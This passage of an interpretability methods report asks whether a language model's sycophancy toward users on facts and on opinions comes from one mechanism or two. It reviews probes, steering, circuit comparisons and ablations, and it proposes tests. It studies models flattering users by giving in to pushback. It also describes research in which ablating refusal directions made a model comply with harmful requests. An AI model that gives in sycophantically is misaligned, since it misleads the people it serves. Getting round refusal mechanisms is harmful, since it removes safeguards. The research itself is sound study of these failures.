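They also compared these models with their base versions, which have not had the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat model. Chat training apparently made the probes transfer less well. It could have done so by giving sycophancy its own mechanism, or by adding features to sycophantic replies while leaving the shared mechanism in place.

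### Perfect transfer from separate mechanisms

Successful transfer can also mislead, because it can occur even when the mechanisms differ. Suppose one component checks facts by retrieving them, another checks sums by calculating them, and both write their results along the same direction in a later layer. A probe or steering vector along that direction will transfer between the two tasks, but ablating either component would disrupt only the task it handles.

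In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two processes may end in one representation. Poulis and colleagues could detect the truth of simple factual statements almost perfectly by layer 4, but the truth of arithmetic statements only much later. At layer 25, however, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on three factual tasks, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. The difference in depth makes separate processes plausible, but Poulis and colleagues did not ablate anything, so it remains open whether different components evaluate the two kinds of statement.

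The same caution applies to sycophancy in Gemma, where the probes may have detected little more than stock phrases of concession. The probe results show that the subtypes look similar at the end of a reply, but they don't show that the same mechanism led to the concession in each case. The steering results are better evidence that the subtypes share a cause, though both vectors could still act on a shared stage that follows two separate mechanisms.

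### Failures peculiar to steering

Steering avoids some of the problems of probes, but a vector works only if later layers still use what it changes. If facts and opinions reach a shared direction at different depths, a layer that suits the factual vector may be too early for the opinion vector. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer where true and false statements were most distinct varied by task.

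Steering also depends on where within a layer it is applied. Genadi and colleagues could steer sycophancy much better through a few attention heads than through the residual stream, and they found that those heads attended disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. A vector that fails in the residual stream might therefore succeed elsewhere in the same model.

Baez and colleagues steered at layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama, not 24 and 16, according to their appendix. They searched the middle third of Llama's layers, and layer 10 is at the early edge of that range, so an earlier layer might have worked better. Trying each transferred vector at several layers would show how much of Llama's weak transfer depends on the choice of layer.

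Baez and colleagues also scaled all their vectors to the same length, which puts a vector dominated by a surface cue at a disadvantage. In the second toy model, A's vector at length 1 raises the shared signal by 1, but B's raises it by only 0.24. To raise the signal by 1, the researcher has to multiply B's vector by a coefficient of about 4, which also moves the cue by about 4. A shift that large may damage the model's replies. To limit such damage, Baez and colleagues allowed at most 10% of replies to be unclassifiable, and that limit could keep the coefficient too low for a cue-heavy vector to have its full effect.

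However, this handicap should make B's vector weak on both subtypes, so it can't by itself explain why Llama's opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy so much more than factual sycophancy. The effect on factual sycophancy may even be an overestimate, because it is the largest change in the rate across the coefficients tested, and random variation alone would make that number greater than zero. A straight line accounted for only 52% of the variance in the factual sycophancy rate as the opinion vector's coefficient varied, compared with more than 90% for the other three combinations of vector and subtype in Llama.

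Saturation can also hide transfer. Even away from the ceilings and floors discussed earlier, a vector may have little effect on a subtype whose internal signal is already strong.

### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Researchers often take two orthogonal directions to be independent. Within a layer, this is true. If r and v have length 1 and r·v = 0, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

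r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h.

But suppose the next layer takes the component along v and adds half of it to the component along r. Removing the component along v then weakens the component along r one layer later, even though v and r were at right angles at the layer where the researcher intervened.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of interaction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which studied how models decline harmful requests. They computed the usual difference-in-means vector for refusal, then searched for a direction orthogonal to it that also controlled refusal. On 128 harmful requests, ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Two orthogonal steering vectors for facts and opinions could likewise alter each other's effects on the model's behavior through later layers.

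Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer considered. By adding this condition to their search, they found several directions in Gemma 2 2B that barely affected one another but still controlled refusal. Ablating more of these directions together made the model comply with more harmful requests. They conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

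The evidence for independent representations is good, but they could still feed a single mechanism. If a later component adds two signals and triggers refusal when the sum is high enough, ablating one signal leaves the other unchanged, and ablating both has a larger effect than ablating either. Both reported findings would then hold even though every refusal passes through the same component. For sycophancy, representational independence would be a much better test than a cosine near zero, but it would show separate inputs rather than separate mechanisms from input to output.

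## Do circuits and ablations settle what probes cannot?

Comparing circuits should reveal more than comparing directions, because a circuit runs from a model's input to its output and researchers test it by intervening on the model. They can count the connections, or edges, that two circuits share, or measure cross-task faithfulness by running one circuit on the other's task. The two methods can disagree, and each can give a misleading count of mechanisms.

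### Variants of a single task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao, reports that 86 of 136 pairs of circuits transferred in only one direction. They studied GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to four tasks each. In indirect object identification, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In entity binding, it reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. The other tasks were addition and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote variants of each task that differed in difficulty, wording or subject matter. One variant, for example, replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

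To find a circuit, they estimated how much each edge contributes to the model's performance. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (z′ − z) · g,

where z is u's activation on the normal prompt, z′ is its activation on a corrupted prompt, and g is the rate at which performance changes with v's input. This is edge attribution patching (EAP). They mainly used a more accurate version, EAP-IG, which calculates g at several points between the two prompts. The circuit consists of the 5% of edges that rank highest.

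| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, and many of those pairs share variants. For example, the eight possible positions of the queried object in the list make 28 pairs in each of two models. The totals therefore represent far fewer than 136 independent tests.

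Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall in faithfulness exceeded a noise floor. To set the floor for a variant, they drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts and measured how much the same circuit's faithfulness differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the difference that only 5% of repetitions exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

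The floor accounts for chance in the choice of test prompts, but not in the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found from two separate halves of one variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58 (shared edges divided by all edges in either). The floor is strict in another respect, because a real comparison scores both circuits on the same prompts, which cancels some of the chance variation.

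### Better and worse circuits

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for one-way transfer, containment and partial overlap. Their tables suggest a third, more mundane explanation, which is that the method finds better circuits on some datasets than on others.

In GPT-2, the circuit found on sentences that name the giver first scored 0.85 on passive sentences, such as "John was given a drink by", while the passive sentences' own circuit scored only 0.52. The passive circuit scored 0.72 on giver-first sentences, 0.13 below their own circuit, so this pair counts as one-way transfer. But the passive circuit did worse even on passive sentences, and the giver-first circuit also beat three other variants' own circuits. These results don't prove that the giver-first mechanism contains the others, because the method may simply have ranked the edges better on giver-first sentences.

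This is a weakness of comparing scores down a column of the two-by-two table, because the comparison assumes that each subtype's own circuit is a good benchmark.

### Failure in both directions

Transfer failed in both directions for seven pairs, which Rai and colleagues consider their strongest evidence that variants of one task can rely on different mechanisms. The table gives the shortfalls in percentage points, first for transfer from the first-named variant to the second, then for the reverse. Where Rai and colleagues published the figures, the last column gives results from the same test with circuits found by another method.

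| Model and pair | Shortfalls with EAP-IG | Edge overlap | Shortfalls with another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names and letters | 27, 13 | 0.30 | 28, 29 (direct ablation) |
| Qwen, names and letters | 8, 27 | 0.39 | 8, 22 (EAP) |
| Llama, names and letters | 14, 10 | 0.38 | 31, 1 (EAP) |
| Llama, three people and added sentence | 6, 24 | 0.47 | EAP circuits did not work |
| Llama, first and last position | 39, 18 | 0.45 | 41, −2 (EAP) |
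| Qwen, third and last position | 54, 12 | 0.46 | no figures |
| Qwen, fourth and last position | 30, 6 | 0.48 | no figures |

With EAP, two of Llama's three failures occur in only one direction. This difference may come from EAP itself, which is cruder than EAP-IG. Of the 59 EAP circuits, 17 recovered less than 30% of the model's performance on their own data, while all 69 EAP-IG circuits recovered more than 30%. The result for names and letters in GPT-2 is the best supported, because it also appears when researchers ablate each edge directly instead of estimating its effect. Two other pairs barely qualify, with shortfalls of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3 and 6.4 points against a floor of 4.7.

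Even the results for names and letters depend on which name prompts the researchers use. In GPT-2, the circuit from both name orders together scored 0.56 on letters, far below the letter circuit's 0.83, while the circuit from giver-first sentences alone scored 0.77. In Qwen, the circuit from recipient-first sentences transferred better. It fell only 4 points short on letters, which is less than the median noise floor for that model and task. If names and letters had separate mechanisms, the order of the names should hardly affect how well a circuit transfers between them.

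The circuits also share many edges. They are the same size, so overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48 mean that each circuit shares 46% to 65% of its edges with the other. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of 0.026. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer either way, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap is a weak predictor of transfer. Circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three transferred perfectly in both directions with an overlap of only 0.36.

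The 5% cutoff could produce some of these failures by itself. Suppose one mechanism has 80 edges and both variants use all of them. Twenty are very important to both variants, 30 matter more for variant A, and 30 matter more for variant B. If researchers keep only the top 50 edges for each variant, each circuit leaves out 30 edges that the other variant needs. The circuits then have an overlap of 0.25, and transfer may fail in both directions. If researchers kept 80 edges, the two circuits would be identical.

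A circuit that keeps 100% of the edges is the full model, so whether a circuit fails to transfer depends on its size. Rai and colleagues plotted faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and the gap between variants changed with size. But they counted successes and failures only at 5%. The evidence would be more convincing if a pair of variants failed to transfer in both directions over a wide range of sizes.

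The results for list position suggest that the differences may be gradual. In Qwen, circuits for neighboring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and last positions. This resembles Shallice's example of the visual field, where distant points can dissociate although they belong to one map.

As a further check, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each one, without using the variant labels. The groups largely matched the variants in all seven pairs. But circuits from these groups separated clearly along the same boundary in only four pairs, and random groups showed a boundary in two pairs.

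### One faithful circuit for two tasks

High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks and looking for a single circuit. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
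| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means that the circuit did worse than the fully corrupted model. Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, while the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might conclude that Llama adds numbers and looks up boxes by one mechanism.

The mixed circuit's edges, however, suggest that it combines two separate mechanisms. Of these edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Across all the mixtures, models and methods tested, 88% to 99% of the edges came from at least one of the single-task circuits. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit includes enough of what a task needs. A circuit that combines two separate mechanisms can therefore be faithful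 on both tasks, just as a combined probe can succeed by adding two unrelated cues.

Rai and colleagues concluded that the tasks use different mechanisms because their circuits didn't transfer, which is the inference this report examines. Whether circuits appear to transfer can depend on the method used to find them, even between tasks, though few people would object to the conclusion for tasks as different as addition and remembering what is in a box. With EAP-IG, Llama's entity-binding circuit scored 0.50 on indirect object identification, while that task's own circuit scored 1.06. With EAP, the entity-binding circuit scored about the same, 0.49, but transfer appeared to succeed because the task's own circuit scored only 0.51.

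The mixture also shows that a 5% cutoff can be generous. The mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges but does equally well on addition. So more than half of the addition circuit's edges were unnecessary for that score, at least when the mixed circuit's other edges are present. Edge overlap counts these unnecessary edges along with the important ones.

### Many circuits for one task

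Circuits can also overlap little when the task and the model are the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify indirect objects, with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. They found two that each got every example right, even with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, similar pairs had overlaps of 5% to 11%.

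Ordinary methods gave unstable circuits too. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from EAP when they changed only the names in the prompts. They also got different circuits from ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, when they changed the order in which it visited the attention heads. Low overlap between circuits for factual and opinion sycophancy would therefore mean little unless we knew how much circuits for factual sycophancy alone overlap when researchers repeat the search.

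Chen and colleagues conclude that a model supports many valid mechanisms for one task. Their results leave room for a less radical conclusion, because a few shared edges may account for much of the model's performance on the task. A set of just 11 edges common to many of their circuits still solved over 90% of the examples. Three of those edges, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one late-layer attention head to the output, solved 86.7% on their own. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy from 100% to about 31%.

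They don't consider these three edges essential, because they found good circuits without them for each order of names separately, though not for both orders together. Circuits with very different edges may therefore share a small core, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common tokens.

There is another reason to doubt that the two circuits with 4.1% overlap are independent. Removing all of one circuit leaves over 90% of the other's edges in place, yet accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing. The thousands of other edges still active may have interfered, but an independent mechanism should have kept accuracy higher.

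### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

The human brain seems to have a language network separate from the regions used for reasoning and other kinds of thought. Hanna and colleagues used both measures to test whether language models have developed a similar division. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they found circuits for five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital. If the division exists, formal circuits should resemble one another and differ from functional ones.

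| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Edge overlap hardly separates formal tasks from functional ones. Grouping tasks with similar patterns of overlap put formal and functional tasks together, while grouping them by cross-task faithfulness put all five formal tasks in a cluster of their own. With circuits made of whole components and of individual neurons, overlap again showed no formal group, and faithfulness showed one more clearly than it had with edges.

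One reason for the disagreement is that overlap counts every edge equally, however much it matters. Another is that the circuits differ in size. Hanna and colleagues let each circuit grow until it reached 85% faithfulness, so the circuit for verb agreement took up 0.71% of the model's edges on average and the one for remembering the colors of objects took up 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24.

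Circuits can also overlap for reasons that have little to do with the task. Every circuit included all the model's MLPs, and most of the edges common to all circuits connected one MLP to another. Removing these shared edges shrank the circuits by at least half but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure of similarity because a circuit scores well on another task only if it includes the parts that matter most there. I find this a persuasive reason to prefer it to overlap, but the scores are very low. A typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. If every failed transfer meant a separate mechanism, almost every one of these tasks would have its own, and there would be essentially no shared formal mechanism. The evidence for a formal group is that transfer, though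 poor, is slightly better within the group than outside it.

Hanna and colleagues clustered tasks by which circuits work on them, so two tasks can share a cluster because a third task's circuit works on both, even if their own circuits don't transfer to each other. They warn that a threshold other than 85% could change the results.

Hanna and colleagues describe naming a country's capital and naming the country for a given capital as nearly the same task. The overlap between the two tasks' circuits was 0.43, which is within the range that Rai and colleagues found for pairs that failed to transfer both ways.

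### Neurons and subspaces

Circuits consist of parts that the architecture provides, such as attention heads and MLPs, but a network may separate two computations along directions that don't correspond to any single part. Suppose two neurons have activations n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b, where one task uses a and another uses b. Silencing either neuron damages both tasks. Removing the direction (1, 1) deletes a and leaves b untouched, and removing (1, −1) does the reverse. Ablating these directions therefore shows a double dissociation that ablating single neurons misses.

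Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such cases in recurrent networks with 256 units, each trained on 11 simple tasks. They compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with reporting the stronger of two stimuli. For each pair of tasks, they looked for two subspaces by sorting the units into groups, by rotating the axes, or by applying a more general linear map that can also stretch and skew the axes. They then ablated each subspace at every time step while the network performed both tasks.

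They scored the results with a double dissociation index. Let d₁ and d₂ be the drops in accuracy on the two intended tasks, and c₁ and c₂ the unintended drops on the other task. The index is

min(d₁, d₂) − max(c₁, c₂),

or zero if that is negative. In another experiment, for example, their networks judged either the motion or the color of a stimulus, with 87.2% accuracy on each. Ablating the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on color. Ablating the color subspace reduced it to 55.8% on color and 84.6% on motion. The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28.

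The results for the opposite-direction and stronger-stimulus tasks depended on the units' activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its activity. Softplus keeps activity positive, while tanh keeps it between −1 and 1.

| Method of separation | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
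| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned sorting of the units did little better in the tanh networks, at 0.08. Someone who lesioned only units would conclude that softplus networks have separate modules for the two tasks and tanh networks don't. In the motion and color networks, even rotation failed to reveal the dissociation, which appeared only under the general linear map.

Saha and colleagues optimized each subspace to contain enough information for its task, and during training they kept the version that seemed to separate the tasks best. The index therefore measures how well a search can separate two tasks, and an arbitrary lesion may separate them less well. Their controls make it unlikely that such a flexible search could separate just anything. Across the ten motion and color networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that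 distorted the space by the same amount and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

They also tried pairs of tasks that share their main computation, such as reporting the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The index never exceeded 0.052, so these tasks didn't dissociate. This helps to rule out the possibility that ablating a subspace disrupts only the network's ability to tell which task it should do. Every task has its own input cue, so if that were the explanation, the overlapping tasks would probably have dissociated too.

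A double dissociation between subspaces does not rule out shared machinery. In the motion and color networks, ablating everything outside the two subspaces reduced accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. A direction can also be readable but have little or no effect on behavior. In these networks, the single directions that best predicted motion and color were almost orthogonal, and each explained over 75% of the variation in its variable, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a point.

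The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues trained one subspace to place paraphrases close together and another to group sentences with the same grammatical structure. They then tested whether each subspace could retrieve the right kind of match for new sentences. In GPT-2 XL, neither subspace had an advantage over the other after the units were sorted. After a general linear map, the syntax subspace retrieved a sentence with matching grammar about 18 times as often as the meaning subspace.

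The paper's abstract calls this a dissociation under ablation, but the language-model experiment involved only retrieval. It shows that grammar and meaning can be read from different subspaces, which probes might also show, but not whether the model relies on those subspaces separately. Saha and colleagues suggest behavioral tests as a next step.

Whether two behaviors have separate mechanisms can thus depend on the level at which researchers look. In the tanh networks, the two tasks use the same units but depend on separable subspaces. The same could be true of sycophancy. Even if ablating attention heads in Llama always reduced factual and opinion sycophancy together, the two could still occupy independent subspaces within those heads' outputs. Conversely, two circuits that share few edges could still pass their results through the same few important ones.

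## What experiments would justify a claim of separate mechanisms?

To justify the claim that Llama has separate mechanisms for factual and opinion sycophancy, a study would have to show that they explain the results better than each serious rival does. Davies warns that evidence favoring a two-route theory over one competitor may not favor it over the others. Researchers should therefore write down the rivals and their predictions before they see any results. At least four accounts could explain why a tool built on one subtype fails on the other:

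- *The cue account.* One mechanism makes the model give in on both facts and opinions, but the tool relied on features of wording or topic that accompany only one of them.
- *The strength account.* One mechanism produces both subtypes, but its signal is stronger or less noisy in one, or the model gives in on that one much more often.
- *The overlap account.* The subtypes share only some of the parts they depend on, or depend on the same parts to different degrees.
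- *The separation account.* The subtypes depend on different parts.

Chater's prawn and peanut allergies fit the overlap account, since both foods pass through one digestive system with a small difference somewhere in it.

A language model uses the same layers to process text and produce words whatever the topic, so the separation account is false if taken literally. Researchers therefore have to specify which part of the processing they mean. A reasonable choice is the part that starts once the model has processed the user's pushback and ends when its activations determine whether it will give in.

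### Matched conversations

Baez and colleagues defined giving in as reversing a position on facts but adopting one on opinions. Their controls for topic, wording and length could not remove this difference.

A new dataset could independently vary the subtype, the assistant's opening position and the user's writing style. For example, the user might claim that Beethoven wrote ten symphonies (he wrote nine) or that his symphonies are better than Mozart's. For each kind of claim, the assistant would open by disagreeing in half the conversations and by declining to take a side in the other half. Half the users would be terse and half chatty. Researchers could also record the activations at the end of the pushback, before the model replies. A probe would then have to predict whether the model will give in, without relying on stock phrases of concession in the reply.

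Suppose researchers train a probe on factual conversations in one style. The accounts predict different losses when they change only the style or only the subtype:

| Account | Only the style changes | Only the subtype changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Large loss | Little loss |
| Strength | Little loss | Loss mainly in one direction, which disappears after matching for strength |
| Overlap | Little loss | Some loss in both directions |
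| Separation | Little loss | Falls to about chance in both directions |

A large loss when only the subtype changes would be evidence against the cue account but would not rule it out. Researchers can vary only the cues they have thought of, and some cues can't be separated from the subtype. For example, a dispute about a fact always involves a claim that someone could check.

Researchers should also choose prompts on which the model gives in equally often for both subtypes, ideally about half the time, so that the rate can rise or fall. They need to confirm those rates on fresh samples, since some prompts will have measured near 50% by chance.

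Researchers would also need to match signal strength, which they could do by adding random noise to the stronger signal. In Gemma, the in-domain AUCs were 0.98 on facts and 0.93 on opinions. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the earlier toy models, noise with about the same standard deviation as the factual activations' natural variation would lower 0.98 to 0.93. If the difference in strength fully explained the asymmetry, transfer would then be equally good in both directions. But the noise would also lower the opinion probe's score on facts from 0.87 to about 0.79, while the factual probe would still score 0.91 on opinions. The asymmetry would widen, so a difference in strength can't be its only cause.

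### How large is an ordinary failure?

Hardly anyone thinks that Llama has separate mechanisms for giving in about geography and about biology, so the loss between two such topics shows how badly a probe transfers when the mechanism is probably the same. Random halves of one topic would give a lower baseline that reflects only chance, like the noise floor in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

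With ten subjects and two subtypes, researchers would have 20 sets of conversations. They could train a probe on each set and test it on the other 19, which gives 380 transfer scores. There are 92,378 ways to divide the 20 sets into two groups of ten, and only one separates all the facts from all the opinions. For every division, researchers can compute how much worse probes transfer between the groups than within them. If the drop for the fact-opinion division isn't among the largest 5%, probes transfer no worse between facts and opinions than across an arbitrary division, and the failed transfer gives no reason to believe in separate mechanisms.

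An ordinary change of topic can't explain an unusually large loss. The cue account could still be right, because facts and opinions may differ in more ways than two topics do. If it is, the loss should shrink toward the ordinary level as researchers match the conversations more closely. If the strength account is right, the loss should shrink toward that level once they match signal strength. The overlap and separation accounts predict that the loss will stay above the ordinary level after this matching.

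### Erasing one direction and measuring both behaviors

In a cross-erasure test, researchers ablate the direction for factual sycophancy and measure both subtypes, then do the same with the direction for opinion sycophancy. If the cue or strength account is right, either erasure should reduce both behaviors, though not always by the same amount. Under the overlap account, each erasure should affect both subtypes but affect its own more. Under the separation account, each should affect only its own subtype.

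These predictions depend on the matched dataset. In the earlier three-entry model, erasing a direction contaminated by a surface cue looked selective even though one variable controlled both behaviors. If the cue is equally common in sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, it cancels out of the difference in means. The direction is then (1, 0, 0), and erasing it stops both behaviors.

In *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, Tang (2026) used cross-erasure to compare a grammatical rule in two languages. English speakers can say "Tom didn't buy anything" but not "Tom bought anything". The Mandarin word *shenme*, "what", can also mean "something", but only in certain contexts, and these differ from the English ones. For example, "perhaps" permits *shenme* but not "anything". Tang measured how much each context raised the probability of "anything"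 or *shenme* relative to a control such as "those things".

For each language, Tang subtracted the average activations in contexts that don't permit the word from those in contexts that do, and ablated the resulting direction at every layer and position. The score was the share of the effect that the ablation removed:

R = 1 − (effect after ablation) / (effect before).

Before running the ablations, Tang defined four possible verdicts. "Shared" meant that the English direction removed more of the Mandarin effect than random directions usually did, both under negation and after words such as "perhaps". The share removed after such words also had to be at most 0.25 below the share removed under negation. "Separate" meant that the direction worked under negation but failed, or did much less, after such words. The other two verdicts were "partial" and "neither", with "neither" meaning that the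 direction didn't outperform the random ones even under negation.

The English direction removed 21% to 76% of the English effect under negation in all 11 models that passed an initial check. It had a larger effect than the random directions on Mandarin negation in only four models, and the other seven received the verdict "neither". But when Tang ablated the Mandarin direction, the ablation affected Mandarin in only seven of the 11 models. In the other four, neither direction had a detectable effect on Mandarin, so the English direction's failure there is not evidence for or against sharing. Of the seven models in which the Mandarin direction did affect Mandarin, one was judged "shared", three showed no effect of the English direction on Mandarin negation, and three showed an uneven effect.

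Tang draws a suitably narrow conclusion that the English direction doesn't reliably transfer to Mandarin. Even this conclusion depends on a measure that Tang added after inspecting the first model, because the planned measure missed most of the Mandarin effect. Tang could classify only seven models on the planned measure, and no verdict had a majority when the ablation covered all layers.

The random directions are also a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for very little of the activations' variation, so removing it changes almost nothing. A better control would erase a direction that accounts for as much variation as the sycophancy direction but distinguishes something irrelevant, such as long prompts from short ones. Tang's additional control, built from adverbs that permit neither word, comes closer to this.

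If each erasure affects both subtypes, researchers might try erasing only what the two have in common. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports such a test on attention heads. The lesions that produced a given type of aphasia in the Cinderella story and in the sandwich instructions shared more heads than chance would predict. But in the seven pairs tested, removing only the shared heads never produced the target aphasia on either task, and neither did removing only the unshared heads. The effect apparently required removing shared and unshared heads together, so researchers would have learned little about the mechanism from counting the shared heads.

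*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found a pattern closer to what the overlap account predicts. The researchers divided a model's important parameters into a core used for all languages and sets that mattered more for one language. Ablating the core made the model's activations worse at predicting brain activity across English, Chinese and French. Ablating a language-specific set worsened predictions most for native speakers of that language. The study measured how well the activations predicted brain activity, so it doesn't show that the model's own use of the languages would break down in the same way.

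### Testing the difference itself

Claiming that an effect on facts differs from an effect on opinions requires testing the difference between them, which statisticians call an interaction. A common mistake is to infer a difference because the effect on facts is significant and the effect on opinions is not. The two effects may be nearly equal and fall just on either side of the significance threshold.

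Neuropsychologists use a similar test for single patients. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* uses a method developed by Crawford, which compares the gap between a patient's two scores with the gap expected in healthy people. A low score on one task and a normal score on the other count as a dissociation only if the gap itself is unusual. In a language model, hundreds of control erasures could replace the healthy people. Researchers would measure how much more each control affects one subtype than the other, then check whether erasing the factual direction produces an unusually large gap.

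A double dissociation needs two such gaps, and a single interaction score can hide the absence of one. For the steering results in Llama, the combined interaction is

(22 − 19) + (59 − 11) = 51 points,

but 48 of those points come from the opinion vector. If each rate came from 500 independent replies and was close to 50%, the factual vector's gap of 3 points would have a standard error of about 4.5. Researchers should therefore test each vector's gap separately and claim a double dissociation only if both pass.

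The choice of scale can also create or remove an interaction. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% are equal in percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 2.25 and the second by 1.5. If both behaviors start at the same rate, the one that rises more in percentage points also rises more in odds, which is another reason to match base rates. State-trace plots avoid the problem because stretching an axis doesn't change whether the points lie on one rising or falling curve.

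The separation account claims that erasing the factual direction leaves opinion sycophancy unchanged, which is harder to test. A nonsignificant result isn't enough to establish this, but researchers can use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They set a margin in advance, say 5 percentage points, and claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −5 and +5. If the same erasure reduces factual sycophancy by 25 points, this margin allows an effect on opinion sycophancy at most a fifth as large.

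Such a test needs a lot of data. With 500 independent replies before the erasure and 500 after it, at rates near 50%, the interval extends 5.2 points to either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit inside the margin even if the measured effect is exactly zero. With 2,000 replies in each condition, it extends 2.6 points, and if the erasure truly has no side effect, the study would have about an 87% chance of showing that any effect is within the margin. Using the same prompts before and after would usually reduce the number of replies needed. Tang's verdict of "neither" doesn't meet this standard, because an effect can fail to exceed those of the random directions without being close to zero.

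### Swapping activations between conversations

Erasure tests whether a behavior depends on a signal, while an interchange intervention tests whether the signal from one subtype can serve the same function in the other.

Suppose Llama gives in about the number of Beethoven's symphonies but refuses to rank him above Mozart. Researchers run it on the first conversation and save its activations in the subspace that they think carries the decision to give in. They then run it on the second conversation and put the saved values into the same subspace, at the same layer and position. For a single direction v of length 1, the new activation is

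h′ = h_opinion + (v · h_factual − v · h_opinion) v,

and everything at right angles to v stays as it was. If the subtypes share the signal, Llama should now agree that Beethoven's symphonies are better. If it starts discussing how many he wrote, the swap has carried over the topic as well.

This method is activation patching restricted to a subspace. Unlike steering, it uses a value that the model produced on a real prompt, so researchers don't have to choose a strength. But the full patched activation can still be one that the model would never produce.

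*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind these tests. Roughly, a simple algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. For example, sycophancy could follow either of two algorithms. One computes a single variable Y, whether to give in, and uses it for every dispute. The other computes Y_F for disputes about facts and Y_O for disputes about opinions, and uses only the relevant one. The two can give identical replies to every ordinary prompt. But copying Y from a factual conversation into one about an opinion changes the reply, while copying Y_F does nothing, because the reply depends on Y_O.

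The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. To find the subspace, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations so that swapping a fixed number of the rotated coordinates has the predicted effect. For sycophancy, they could fit one rotation on pairs of factual conversations and another on pairs of opinion conversations, then test both on swaps within and between subtypes.

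With matched conversations, the cue account predicts that swaps between subtypes will work about as well as swaps within them. The strength account allows swaps between subtypes to work better in one direction than the other, since a weak signal from one subtype may not be enough to change a reply in the other. The overlap account predicts that swaps between subtypes will work less often than swaps within them but more often than control swaps. Only the separation account predicts that swaps will work within each subtype but will work no more often between subtypes than control swaps do.

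Suppose swaps within the opinion conversations change 80% of replies, swaps from facts to opinions change 45%, and control swaps change 10%. After subtracting the control rate, swaps from facts have (45 − 10) / (80 − 10), or half, the effect of swaps within opinions. That would fit partly shared mechanisms better than fully shared or fully separate ones.

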